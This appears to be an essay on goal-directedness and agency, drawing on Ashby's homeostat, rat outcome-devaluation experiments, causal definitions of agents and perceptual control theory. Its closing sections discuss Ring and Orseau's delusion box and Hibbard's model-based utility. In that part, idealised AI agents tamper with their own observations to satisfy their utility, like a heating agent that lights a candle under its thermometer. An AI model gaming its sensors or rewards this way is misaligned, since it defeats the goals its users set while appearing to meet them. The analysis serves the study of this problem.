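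They apply the idea so widely that even a rock falling down a well counts as slightly goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. Agency also requires fields inside the system. A swimmer dragged out to sea by a current moves in a goal-directed way, but not as an agent. A swimmer who heads out to get away from noisy children acts as an agent, because her own wants direct her muscles.

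The beetle shows that an outside signal can be indispensable for persistence. Plasticity of means is much harder to explain that way. Versions A and B of the delivery robot are in the same radio field in front of the same locked door, but only B gets in, because of its program. Babcock and McShea grant that internal mechanisms are necessary and that their theory doesn't predict which things will show goal-directed behaviour when they enter a field. They could also say that B's program, or a rat's memory of a maze, is a larger internal structure directing smaller parts. "External" would then mean outside the part that receives the guidance, which they allow, but their theory would no longer give a reason to favour the sky over the brain as the source of guidance.

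If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be measurable. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed measuring it through persistence and plasticity. Any such score depends on which trials are chosen, so it is meaningful only alongside a list of the disturbances tested. Suppose someone releases the delivery robots from 100 places in the building, 60 of which have a clear path to the room. Version A might succeed from those 60, and Version B, with its wall-following rule, from 95. If all 100 places were in the corridor with the door open, both versions would score 100. A marble would also score 100 if every trial began inside the bowl.

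### Sorting with elements that refuse to move

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) describes a computer experiment that applies obstruction to something much simpler than an insect. The experiment removed the central controller from familiar procedures for sorting numbers. Each element of the list carried its own number and followed its own rule. In one version, each element compared its number with its neighbours' numbers and swapped places with a neighbour if the two were in the wrong order.

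The experimenters then made some elements faulty. One kind never started a swap but let others move it, and the other kind could not move at all. Lists with a few faulty elements could still get close to full order. Sometimes a list became less ordered before it became more ordered, which the experimenters called "delayed gratification". With some of the procedures, this happened more as they added faults. They took it as a very basic form of the ability to move away from a goal in order to reach it, as James's frog does under the jar.

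If the 5 in the list 5, 1, 2 never starts a swap, the 1 can still swap with it, and then the 2 can, which puts the list in order. Either element in a pair can start a swap, so the list gets sorted without any element finding a new means. But if the 2 in the list 3, 2, 1 will not move at all, neither the 3 nor the 1 can get past it. The elements are then stuck, like Version A at its door, although exchanging the two ends would sort the list.

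Whether a list ever moves away from its goal depends on how one scores it. In 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, in which only one neighbouring pair is right, so the list seems further from its goal. Another score counts all pairs, neighbouring or not, in which the larger number comes first. The same swap lowers that count from three to two. Any swap of two neighbours in the wrong order lowers it by exactly one, so by this score the procedure never moves the list away from its goal. The frog, however, does get further from the surface when it descends.

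The sorting rule also contains no description of the finished list, so the case for a goal can't rest on the kind of inner representation Okasha looks for. Someone who defines goals purely by where a system ends up can still say the list has one. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that parts following simple local rules can tolerate faults without a special rule for them.

### What a built-in detour can pass

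The jumping spider *Portia* fits Version B better. It hunts other spiders and makes long detours to reach them, losing sight of its prey on the way. Okasha reports experiments that found a much simpler mechanism than route planning, although the spider seems to scan the ground and plan a route before it sets off. It chooses its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines, and in its usual surroundings this rule leads it round by the most direct route.

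A hunt like this meets the behavioural standard for a blocked route, and the spider doesn't have to learn anything during it. The same goes for Version B at the locked door. B's designer could add separate rules for a locked kitchen, a broken arm, a moved beacon and crossed steering wires. B would then pass a test of every kind of obstruction described above, and somebody who watched each test once couldn't tell whether it was following rules or learning.

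Adding more obstructions to the test is only a partial remedy. Failure at an obstruction B's designer didn't think of exposes a gap in its rules, but success may only mean that a rule was more general than the tester supposed. Leaving the same door locked and testing B again the next day reveals more, because B will try the door again before making its detour, exactly as it did the first time.

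## Learning from what one's actions bring about

A delivery robot that skips the locked door on the second day has kept something from the first. It may have kept only a setting that happened to end the trouble, with no record of what went wrong or why the new setting works. In *Design for a Brain*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) built a theory of adaptation on little more than that. One of his examples was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or stalk them, but it later learns to sit where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby wanted to know what sort of mechanism could improve its own behaviour without being told which change to make.

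### A second loop around the first

Ashby's answer, which he called *ultrastability*, uses two feedback loops. The inner loop is ordinary control, like a thermostat's. The outer loop monitors the *essential variables*, the quantities that must stay within limits if the animal is to survive, and it can change the inner loop's settings. The process runs as follows:

1. The inner loop acts on its surroundings with its current settings.
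2. As long as the essential variables stay within their limits, the settings stay the same.
3. If an essential variable crosses a critical value, which lies somewhat inside the fatal limit, a setting jumps to a new value.
4. The inner loop runs with the new setting for long enough to show whether it works.
5. If the trouble continues, the setting jumps again. If the variable comes back within its limits, the jumping stops and the last setting stays in place.

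With $\theta$ for the settings and $v$ for an essential variable with critical values $L$ and $H$, the outer loop's rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \theta_t & \text{if } L \le v_t \le H \\ \text{another setting} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby, matches the loops to two kinds of disturbance. Small, frequent disturbances shift the system's variables, and the inner loop corrects them. Occasional larger ones change how the surroundings respond, so the inner loop may need new settings.

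Crossed steering wires are a change of the second kind. Suppose an engineer gives Version A of the delivery robot an outer loop that reverses the steering whenever the angle to the beacon exceeds 60°. After a mechanic crosses the wires, an error of 10° grows past 60° within 1.8 seconds. The outer loop then reverses the steering, the error shrinks, and the robot steers normally from then on. Ashby gave the example of an autopilot connected to the ailerons in reverse. An ordinary autopilot would increase every roll until the aeroplane crashed, whereas an ultrastable one would increase the roll only until it was large enough to trigger a new setting.

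The same outer loop would not help Version A at the locked door, because the angle there stays at zero and never triggers a change. To escape, the robot would need to monitor something that goes wrong there, such as the time since its last delivery, and one of its settings would have to send it another way. Ashby found the same weakness in animals, which spit out bitter strychnine but have no defence against a tasteless poison. He also cites a medical report of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

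### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, to test this reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A magnet's distance from its central position controlled the current that its unit sent to the other three, and the currents from those units pushed the magnet one way or the other. Each connection had a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these, the magnets settled in the centre and returned there after a push, while with others they swung further and further out.

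A stepping switch on each unit could choose among 25 settings, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations for the whole machine. Ashby took the values for these settings from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung out to about 45°, a relay closed and its unit's switch moved to the next setting every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

In one experiment, Ashby used a single unit whose output fed back into itself, and he reversed that connection by hand. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved once to a new setting, and that setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth returned the magnet to the centre.

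In a harder trial, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he thought of only after finishing the machine. This made the machine unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the new settings had depended on the fibre even though nothing in the machine represented it. Version B can't adapt to an unforeseen change in this way, because its detour is built in.

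### A thousand parts

The homeostat found its settings quickly because it had only four units. Ashby calculated what would happen in a much larger system. Suppose it has $N$ parts, and each part has a probability $p$ of becoming stable in any given second. If all the parts must succeed in the same second, the average wait is

$$T_1 = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^N.$$

If they succeed one after another, and each keeps its success while the next one searches, the average wait is only

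$$T_2 = \frac{N}{p}.$$

With a thousand parts and a probability of one half, $T_1$ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. $T_2$ is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Ashby gives "about 8 minutes" for $T_2$ because he divides 1,000 by two, although his formula divides it by a half. If all the parts search at once and each keeps its own success, the wait is about eleven seconds, which is the average time for the slowest of a thousand parts. Ashby gives half a second, but even a single part takes two seconds on average. These errors don't affect his argument, since any of the shorter times is practical and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds is not.

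Crystals grow in the second way. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at the same instant. But once a crystal has begun to form, each molecule that arrives in the right position can stick to it, wherever the others are.

A system has the same difficulty if it needs one setting that suits many situations. If a random setting has a one in ten chance of suiting each situation, and finding a setting for one situation takes a second on average, finding one that suits three takes 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty takes about 320 billion years. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat into a simulated robot and found that the time taken increased with the number of units.

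### What blind search lacks

In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each new trial is "only different" from the last, with no tendency to be better. When the homeostat's magnet swings out, it triggers a change in the machine's settings but does not determine what the new settings will be. A setting that almost worked has no more influence on the next choice than a hopeless one. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead use the size of each reward to set the direction and amount of the next adjustment.

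The homeostat also has no memory of its earlier solutions. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to search again. Ashby points out that a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. Version C of the delivery robot does a little better, since a failure at the door does not change the kitchen's count.

A blind search also cannot prepare for a danger it has not met. If one position of the magnets released a spring that dragged them all away, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. Its method works only when errors grow slowly enough to be corrected. If the delay between trials is too short, the homeostat may abandon a good setting before its benefit appears, but a longer delay keeps a bad setting in place for longer.

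Dividing a system into separate parts would let it keep some of what it has learned. Ashby cites an experiment in which the experimenter placed pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of a sea anemone's mouth. The anemone accepted both for eight or ten trials and then took only the meat. When the experimenter moved to the other side of the mouth, the anemone accepted the paper again until that side had learned too. The first side kept what it had learned, but none of it carried over to the second. Ashby thought that brains must lie somewhere between full connection and full separation, with parts that are sometimes connected and sometimes independent.

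### Does the rat know what the lever does?

Ashby thought that ultrastability could account for some animal learning. In an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, a rat received shocks through the floor of a box until it pressed a pedal. At first it jumped, squealed and bit the floor, and eventually hit the pedal by accident. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby argued that an ultrastable system would go through the same changes.

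This learning curve doesn't show whether the rat has learned that pressing the pedal stops the shock or whether the shock has simply come to trigger pressing. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities by changing something after training and watching whether the behaviour changes with it.

One method breaks the link between the action and its outcome. A common measure of that link is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no press}).$$

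Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of a reward in each second that it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. $\Delta P$ is then 0.05. If the experimenter starts giving free rewards, with the same 5 per cent chance, in the seconds without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero. Pressing still leads to a reward as often as before, so a mechanism that only strengthened whatever came just before a reward would keep the rat pressing. Lynn Hammond (1980) used a schedule of this kind with thirsty rats and water, and the rats pressed much less once pressing no longer raised their chance of getting water.

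Free rewards might also reduce pressing because the animal is full or busy drinking, so a drop in pressing is not enough to show that the animal has learned what pressing brings about. Later experiments therefore gave rats two actions that earned different rewards. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1998 that free deliveries of one reward mainly reduced the action that earned the same reward, whereas fullness or distraction would have reduced both actions.

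The other method keeps the link between action and outcome but makes the outcome worthless. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever, and the other kind arrived whatever they did. After the rats had eaten one of the foods, Adams and Dickinson injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea and made that food repulsive to them. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food.

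Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to eat in the same box, so general sickness or fear of the box can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty, because no pellets arrived. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food.

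The rats changed their behaviour before the lever had given them a bad pellet. The homeostat could not do this, because it changes its settings only after the current ones have led to trouble.

Even so, the rats may have to taste the food again after becoming ill before they work less for it. In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, rats that became ill once after earning a sugar solution kept pressing for it if they had not tasted it since, while rats that had tasted it again pressed less. The animal apparently has to discover that it no longer likes the food before its behavior can change.

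### How an action becomes a habit

Long practice can remove this sensitivity. Adams (1982) trained some rats until they had earned 100 food pellets and others until they had earned 500, at one pellet per press. Making the food repulsive reduced pressing after the shorter training but had no clear effect after the longer training. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing even if the animal no longer wants the food.

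Dickinson, Adams and D. J. Nicholas found in 1983 that the schedule of rewards matters as well as the amount of practice. On a *ratio* schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so extra presses earn little. After similar amounts of training, only the rats on the ratio schedule remained sensitive to the value of the food.

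Dickinson's explanation was that an animal learns what its action does by noticing that more of the action brings more of the reward. It has little chance to notice this on an interval schedule, or after long practice on any schedule, when it has come to press at a steady rate. In 2010, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats that practise two actions for two different foods can stay goal-directed for much longer. Dickinson's explanation would also account for this, because rats that switch between the actions can keep noticing what each one brings.

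A habit is useful as long as the world stays the same, because it takes less time and attention than working out the consequences of an action. But a person acting from habit no longer checks whether the reason for the habit still holds. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and drives towards the office still wants to reach the shops, but a familiar turning has triggered the usual route to work.

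The evidence that overtraining produces habits is weaker in humans. Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days went on pressing. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people less sensitive to the outcome's value. Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered study in four laboratories and also found no overall effect of training. In an exploratory analysis that would need a separate test, longer training seemed to produce habits in less stressed participants, while more stressed participants already seemed to act out of habit after moderate training.

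Long practice probably does build habits in people, but these experiments may miss them because volunteers who have time to think can often override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people to press particular keys for particular symbols and then changed some of the pairings. When participants had to answer very quickly, those with long practice often pressed the old key. With a little more time, they pressed the new one.

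### Agents as systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more general test, based on causal models. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and compares a firm that sets a price with a rock that blocks a pipe. The rock may be exactly the right size to stop the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The firm would charge a different price if its customers were more or less sensitive to price and it knew this.

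Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two chances swap and a mouse that is aware of the change should go left. If the ice also becomes so slippery that $p$ is 0.25, the two changes cancel out, and the mouse should go right again.

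The definition depends on a distinction between an event and the *mechanism* behind it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, changes only an event, so the mouse cannot adapt. If $q$ is changed for every trial, the mechanism itself is different, and a mouse that learns from repeated trials can adapt. Kenton and colleagues also represent the mouse's decision rule as a mechanism, so an experimenter can alter the other mechanisms one at a time and record whether the decision rule changes in response. Given enough of these experiments and certain assumptions, their algorithms can identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

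Under the definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat and the process that created it together count as one. Suppose someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They say the same of a trained policy whose parameters no longer change.

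Version B of the delivery robot is like the thermostat. If the building's owner locks the usual door for good, B still tries it first every morning, because its rule has not changed. A designer who had known about the lock would have sent B straight to the kitchen. Version C changes its route after four failures without its designer's help, so it meets the definition, at least for changes at the door. It doesn't meet the definition for every change, because it never rechecks the route with the lower count and so can't detect when that route improves.

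The result for B also depends on what the experimenter records. B never adapts if the decision is which entrance it tries first, but if the decision is which entrance it finally uses, and the model leaves out the bump against the door, B seems to change its policy from the door to the kitchen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, accept this dependence and say that agency is relative to the variables in the model. That position is reasonable, but it means people must agree on what to measure before they can tell whether a system is an agent.

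It is also unclear how far the creation process should extend. If a plumber picked the rock because it fitted the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would adapt to a wider pipe, even though the rock is no different from one that rolled there. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead leaves out a system's origin. Its test is whether someone can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about a hidden situation, and its actions as a solution to a decision problem about that situation. Two identical thermostats would then get the same result even if one had come together by chance. However, the result concerns how one can interpret a thermostat, and the thermostat would still switch on the cooling in a cold room.

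Another difficulty is deciding what counts as informing a system of a change. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed. It is easy to tell a person that the heater now cools, but there is no obvious way to tell a thermostat short of rewiring it. If rewiring counted as informing, almost any device would meet the definition. The definition is easier to apply to systems that learn from repeated trials, because the trials supply the information.

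Later work treats adaptation as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and which changes in the world and in its goal it can handle. After someone locks the door, C fails four trips before it adapts. The kitchen would have worked seven times in ten, so C makes 2.8 fewer deliveries on average because of the delay. From then on, C does as well as the building allows. A score like this is more informative than a yes or no, though it depends on which changes the tester tries.

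In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, proved for a restricted class of decision problems that a system that adapts well to many different changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. They extract the model from the system's choices by mixing two situations in different proportions and finding the point at which the preferred decision changes.

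The delivery robot is a simple example. Suppose the usual door is locked on a fraction $q$ of days, so that it works with probability $1 - q$. An ideal robot that knows $q$ should switch to the kitchen as soon as $1 - q$ falls below the kitchen's success rate. An observer who finds that it switches at $q = 0.3$ can infer from this policy, without opening the robot, that the kitchen works 70 per cent of the time. The theorem does not imply that the robot learned this rate by trial and error, and it doesn't apply to a robot like C that handles only a few changes.

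### Where the tests disagree

The two animal tests and the causal definition often give different results for the same system. The table adds a route planner that finds the best plan from a map it never updates. In the last column, the system has time to learn, and each machine is assessed separately from its designer.

| System | The outcome now comes without the action | The outcome loses its value before the next attempt | The action has a new effect |
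|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | No change | No change | No change in its rule |
| Version C | No change | No change | Changes route |
| Route planner with a fixed map | No change | Changes plan | No change |
| Rat after short training | Presses less | Presses less | Changes |
| Rat after long training | Slow to change | Keeps pressing | Changes |

Version C satisfies the causal definition when the door stops working, but it fails both animal tests. If a colleague starts carrying up any parcel that C leaves behind, C still drives to the room, because it keeps a count of how often each route has worked but has no count for staying where it is. C also keeps delivering parcels when the recipient no longer wants them, because nothing in the program represents what a delivery is worth.

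The route planner has the opposite strengths to C. In the terms that MacDermott and colleagues use, it can handle a change of goal but not a change in the world. If its user gives the destination a lower value, it changes its plan at once, without needing a bad trip first. But it will send the user to a closed road every day, because failed trips don't change its map.

Whether the overtrained rat adapts depends on when the experimenter measures its behaviour. In the devaluation test the rat gets no food, so it has no new evidence about what pressing brings, and it keeps pressing out of habit. If the lever starts to deliver the repulsive pellets again, the rat can learn from them and stop pressing. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has stabilized, so by their definition the rat still adapts. Adams and Dickinson measured behaviour before the rat could learn this way, because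 they wanted to know whether it was already pressing for the sake of the food.

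## Goals that are not fixed by the sensors

Learning from consequences only helps if the system detects the right ones. Suppose a heating controller learns from a thermometer and can light a candle under it. The candle raises the reading to 20 °C within a minute while the room stays at 15 °C, so the controller learns to light candles. It has kept its goal, found a new means and improved with practice, but it hasn't warmed the room.

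One might say that a better controller's goal would not be "hard-wired to the sensors". That can mean three different things:

- The goal is about the world and not about a reading.
- The system can hold the goal when nothing around it signals the goal.
- The goal can change without anyone rebuilding the system.

An ordinary thermostat gives a different result for each. Suppose it is set to 20 °C, the room is at 15 °C, and a candle under the sensor adds 10 °C to the reading.

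The thermostat's goal is about its sensor reading, not the room's actual temperature. If the sensor reads 25 °C in a cold room, the boiler stays off. The people who bought the thermostat wanted a warm room, but nothing inside it represents the room as distinct from the sensor.

The thermostat does hold its goal without a signal. When everything in the house is at 12 °C, the dial is still set to 20 °C and the boiler runs. The candle changes the reading but not the setting. Version A of the delivery robot does worse because if the beacon's battery runs out, the robot has no angle to measure and no direction to steer in.

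The thermostat's goal can also change without a rebuild, but only to another reading of the same sensor. Anyone can turn the dial to 18 °C, and someone who knows about the candle can turn it to 30 °C so that the boiler runs until the room reaches 20 °C. No setting makes the thermostat control the humidity or the temperature on the far side of the room.

### The missing goal object

The 1943 feedback account has trouble with goals that nothing signals. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct its behaviour at some point. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked their account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), and Israel Scheffler later developed the objection. The standard example is a cat that crouches at a mousehole after the mouse has gone. The argument runs:

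1. On the 1943 account, behaviour has a goal when signals from the goal guide it.
2. There is no mouse in the hole, so no signals come from a mouse.
3. The cat is nevertheless waiting for a mouse.
4. So signals from the goal cannot be what gives the cat's behaviour its goal.

People are often in the cat's position. Someone can search the house all morning for keys that fell down a drain the night before.

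The smell of mouse may well explain why the cat chose that hole, but the cat is trying to catch a mouse, not a smell. The 1943 definition of a goal has a similar problem, since it requires the system to reach a "definite correlation" with another object or event. Taylor pointed out that the paper never defines "correlation", and that the word ordinarily means a mutual relationship between two things. A cat can't have such a relationship with a mouse that isn't there. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper.

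The 1943 paper's own notion of error suggests a better answer. Error is the difference between a system's present state and its goal, and that difference can exist without any object sending out a signal. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a cold house receives no signal from a room at 20 °C, because no such room exists yet. It needs only its set point and a reading of the room's current temperature.

In *The Things We Do*, Gary Cziko describes how a car's cruise control works. When the driver presses "set", the system stores an electrical signal that represents the car's current speed and uses it as the set point. The stored signal remains even if a steep hill slows the car. Similarly, a cat could carry an internal standard for "mouse caught", and the error would last as long as the mouse hole stayed empty. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives a related explanation of how people find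 misplaced car keys, in which past experience rather than anything in the future guides the search.

The drawback of this reply is that it looks inside the cat, which the 1943 method did not allow because it considered only inputs and outputs. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noted that the critics mainly attacked this black-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides largely took the concept of feedback for granted. So the empty mousehole is a good objection to defining goals by outward signals, but it does not count against feedback systems with an internal set point.

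It is still unclear what it means to say that a goal is "inside" a system. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, doubts that simple goal-directed systems can literally represent their goals. This hardly matters for a cruise control, because its stored voltage works the same way whether or not we call it a representation. It matters more for the cat, because nobody has found the internal state that stands for "mouse caught".

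### What the cat would do

Someone who prefers to explain goals without referring to the cat's internal workings can appeal to what the cat *would* do. If a mouse came out, the cat would chase and catch it, and that fact might be enough to make catching a mouse its goal.

Tugby shows that this reply has the same problem as defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck the glass. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would go to the salmon and would not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Requiring the cat to keep its present state of mind until the chase is over would deal with the salmon, but not with obstacles outside the animal, such as shadows that always make a bird of prey miss. Ruling out every possible obstacle leaves only the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which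 is true of anything.

Scheffler also pointed out that the cat would pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared. Its readiness to chase a mouse therefore does not show that it is waiting for a mouse rather than cream, even if there is a mouse in the hole. Tugby suggests considering whether goal-directedness is a real property of the cat that explains what it would do, rather than just the fact that it would do those things.

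These counterexamples are a much bigger problem for a definition than for an experiment. An experimenter can keep salmon out of the room. She can also let the cat drink cream until it takes no more (a form of outcome devaluation) and see whether it returns to the hole. If it returns, it probably wasn't waiting for cream, but if it stays away, it may just be full.

### Detection systems and representations

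An internal standard lets a system keep its goal when the goal object is missing, but a false cue can still satisfy the standard. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny used the term *detection system* for a mechanism that links one cue to one response. For example, a dead ant gives off oleic acid, and workers carry anything that smells of it to the refuse pile. In 1958, Edward O. Wilson and colleagues reported that workers even carried off live, struggling nestmates daubed with chemicals from dead ants. In a thermostat, which has the same structure, the cue is a warm sensor and the response is switching off the boiler.

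A detection system works well as long as its cue is reliable. Sterelny was interested in what happens when it isn't, especially when other animals gain by faking the cue. For example, females in one group of fireflies imitate the flashes of other species' females and eat the males that respond.

A system can improve on this by using several cues for the same thing, so that no single false cue can mislead it. It can also have an internal state that tracks some feature of the world without being tied to any one response, which Sterelny called a *decoupled representation*. An animal that keeps track of where a leopard is can use that information to run, climb, stay quiet, or avoid the place the next day. A single candle would not fool a thermostat with five thermometers, but the thermostat would still have only one use for the information.

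Using a belief in many ways probably also makes errors in it easier to find. A person who wrongly believes the room is warm takes off her coat, starts to shiver and looks at the thermometer again. A thermostat's reading controls only the boiler, so the thermostat has no other action whose failure could reveal the error caused by the candle.

In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) argues that *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, and *Daphnia*, a water flea, move towards the best overall place in their surroundings, taking several competing features into account. An alga needs light, for example, but too much light can damage it. Pollon calls this movement "utopic behaviour" and uses it to dispute the idea that simple organisms start out with single-cue systems.

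If Pollon is right, the number of cues is a poor way to tell simple systems from sophisticated ones. It doesn't follow that an alga has a goal about the world. Suppose it moves so as to increase

$$w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2,$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are two sensory signals and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed. An experimenter who fakes both signals can still send it to a place where it will starve.

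### Behaviour as the control of perception

Perceptual control theory, which William T. Powers first proposed, holds that animals and people, like thermostats, act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference levels. In his book chapter *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution*, Cziko argues for the theory on the grounds that an organism knows its surroundings only through its senses and so can control only what it senses. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* likewise describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

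The theory explains why no two drives to work involve the same movements. Wind, traffic and bends in the road keep changing, and the driver varies her steering to keep the view of the lane as it should be. A theory that she had learned a fixed set of movements could not explain this.

It also fits some very simple organisms. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can't sense where food is from a distance. As Cziko describes, it swims straight while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. This usually gets it to food. But in 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the bacteria also gather around some chemicals that they can't use as food. The bacteria control a signal from their receptors, and these chemicals affect that signal as a candle affects a thermostat.

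Powers proposed a test to find out what a system controls. The experimenter guesses at a variable, disturbs it, and watches whether the system cancels the disturbance. Holding a candle near a thermostat raises its reading without warming the rest of the room, and the thermostat acts to bring the reading back down. Opening a window on the far side of the room, with the sensor shielded from the draught, cools that part of the room without changing the reading, and the thermostat does nothing. Both results show that the thermostat controls the reading.

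People do better than this, and the theory explains how with a hierarchy of feedback systems. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken presents everyday purposes as the work of such a hierarchy, where higher systems act by changing the reference levels of lower ones. Cziko gives the example of a teenager who learned to drive in summer and is driving in snow for the first time. Taking a corner at 15 miles an hour is no longer safe. His higher goal of getting round the corner stays the same, but he has to lower his reference level for speed, and he finds the right value partly by trial and error.

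A two-level heating system shows what a hierarchy can do about a candle. The lower level is the thermostat, with 10 °C added to its reading. The upper level reads a second thermometer on the far wall and adjusts the thermostat's set point:

$$\frac{dT_{\text{set}}}{dt} = k\,(20 - T_{\text{far}}).$$

The far thermometer reads 15 °C, so the upper level raises the set point. Once the set point passes 25 °C, the boiler comes on, and the system can settle with the room at 20 °C and the set point at about 30 °C. A person who knew about the candle would turn up the dial in the same way.

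If someone puts an equally strong candle under the far thermometer, it reads 25 °C. The upper level lowers the set point, and the room cools to 10 °C, where the far thermometer reads 20 °C. A third level would need a third thermometer, and so on. A hierarchy therefore resolves the objection about the missing mouse, because each level has its own stored reference. It also lets most goals change without a rebuild. But the top level still has a reference level for a perception, and faking that perception satisfies it.

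A defender of the theory can reply that people, too, can only find out about the world through their senses. That is true, but what they want is a separate matter. Suppose someone in a freezing house could either mend the boiler or take a drug that would make her feel warm until she died of cold. Most people would mend the boiler, although the drug would bring the perception of warmth closer to its reference level. Perhaps refusing the drug controls a higher perception, such as seeing herself as safe. But if "perception" includes her present judgement about a future she will never perceive, the theory no longer conflicts with the claim that her goal is about the world.

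In 1978, Powers wrote that the arguments about inner purposes, including his own earlier ones, had all been qualitative and had not settled the issue. Later research on idealised artificial agents produced a more exact version of this particular disagreement.

### The delusion box

An agent's *utility function* gives a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. The outcome can be an observation $o$ or a state of the world $s$:

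$$V_o(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o), \qquad V_s(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what highly capable agents would do if they could tamper with their own observations. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and its environment. The agent can program the box with any function $d$, so that instead of the true observation it receives

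$$o_t = d(o_t^{\text{true}}).$$

A candle under a thermometer is a crude delusion box. Suppose a heating agent has time to do only one of two things. It can try to repair the boiler, which succeeds eight times in ten, or it can light the candle, which almost always brings the reading to 20 °C but never warms the room. An outcome is worth 1 if the temperature is right and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Chance that the thermometer reads 20 °C | Chance that the room is at 20 °C |
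|---|---|---|
| Mend the boiler | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Light the candle | 0.99 | 0 |

An agent with utility $u(o)$ compares 0.80 with 0.99 and lights the candle, while an agent with utility $u(s)$ compares 0.80 with 0 and mends the boiler, even if both have exactly the same beliefs. The first agent correctly predicts that the room will stay cold, but its utility function gives that fact no weight. More intelligence would only help it find better ways to manipulate the sensor.

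Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent: one sought reward, one pursued a goal it recognised from its observations, one tried to predict its observations correctly, and one sought knowledge. They argued that the first three would use the box but the knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it would learn nothing new from a box it had programmed itself. That agent stays in contact with the world because it can still learn something there, not because it has a goal about how the world should be.

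### Utility defined on a model

Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, then applies its utility function to the states in that model. A heating agent built this way would model the candle as warming the thermometer and the boiler as warming the room. It would use the thermometer as evidence about the room, and would assign no value to a reading it had faked.

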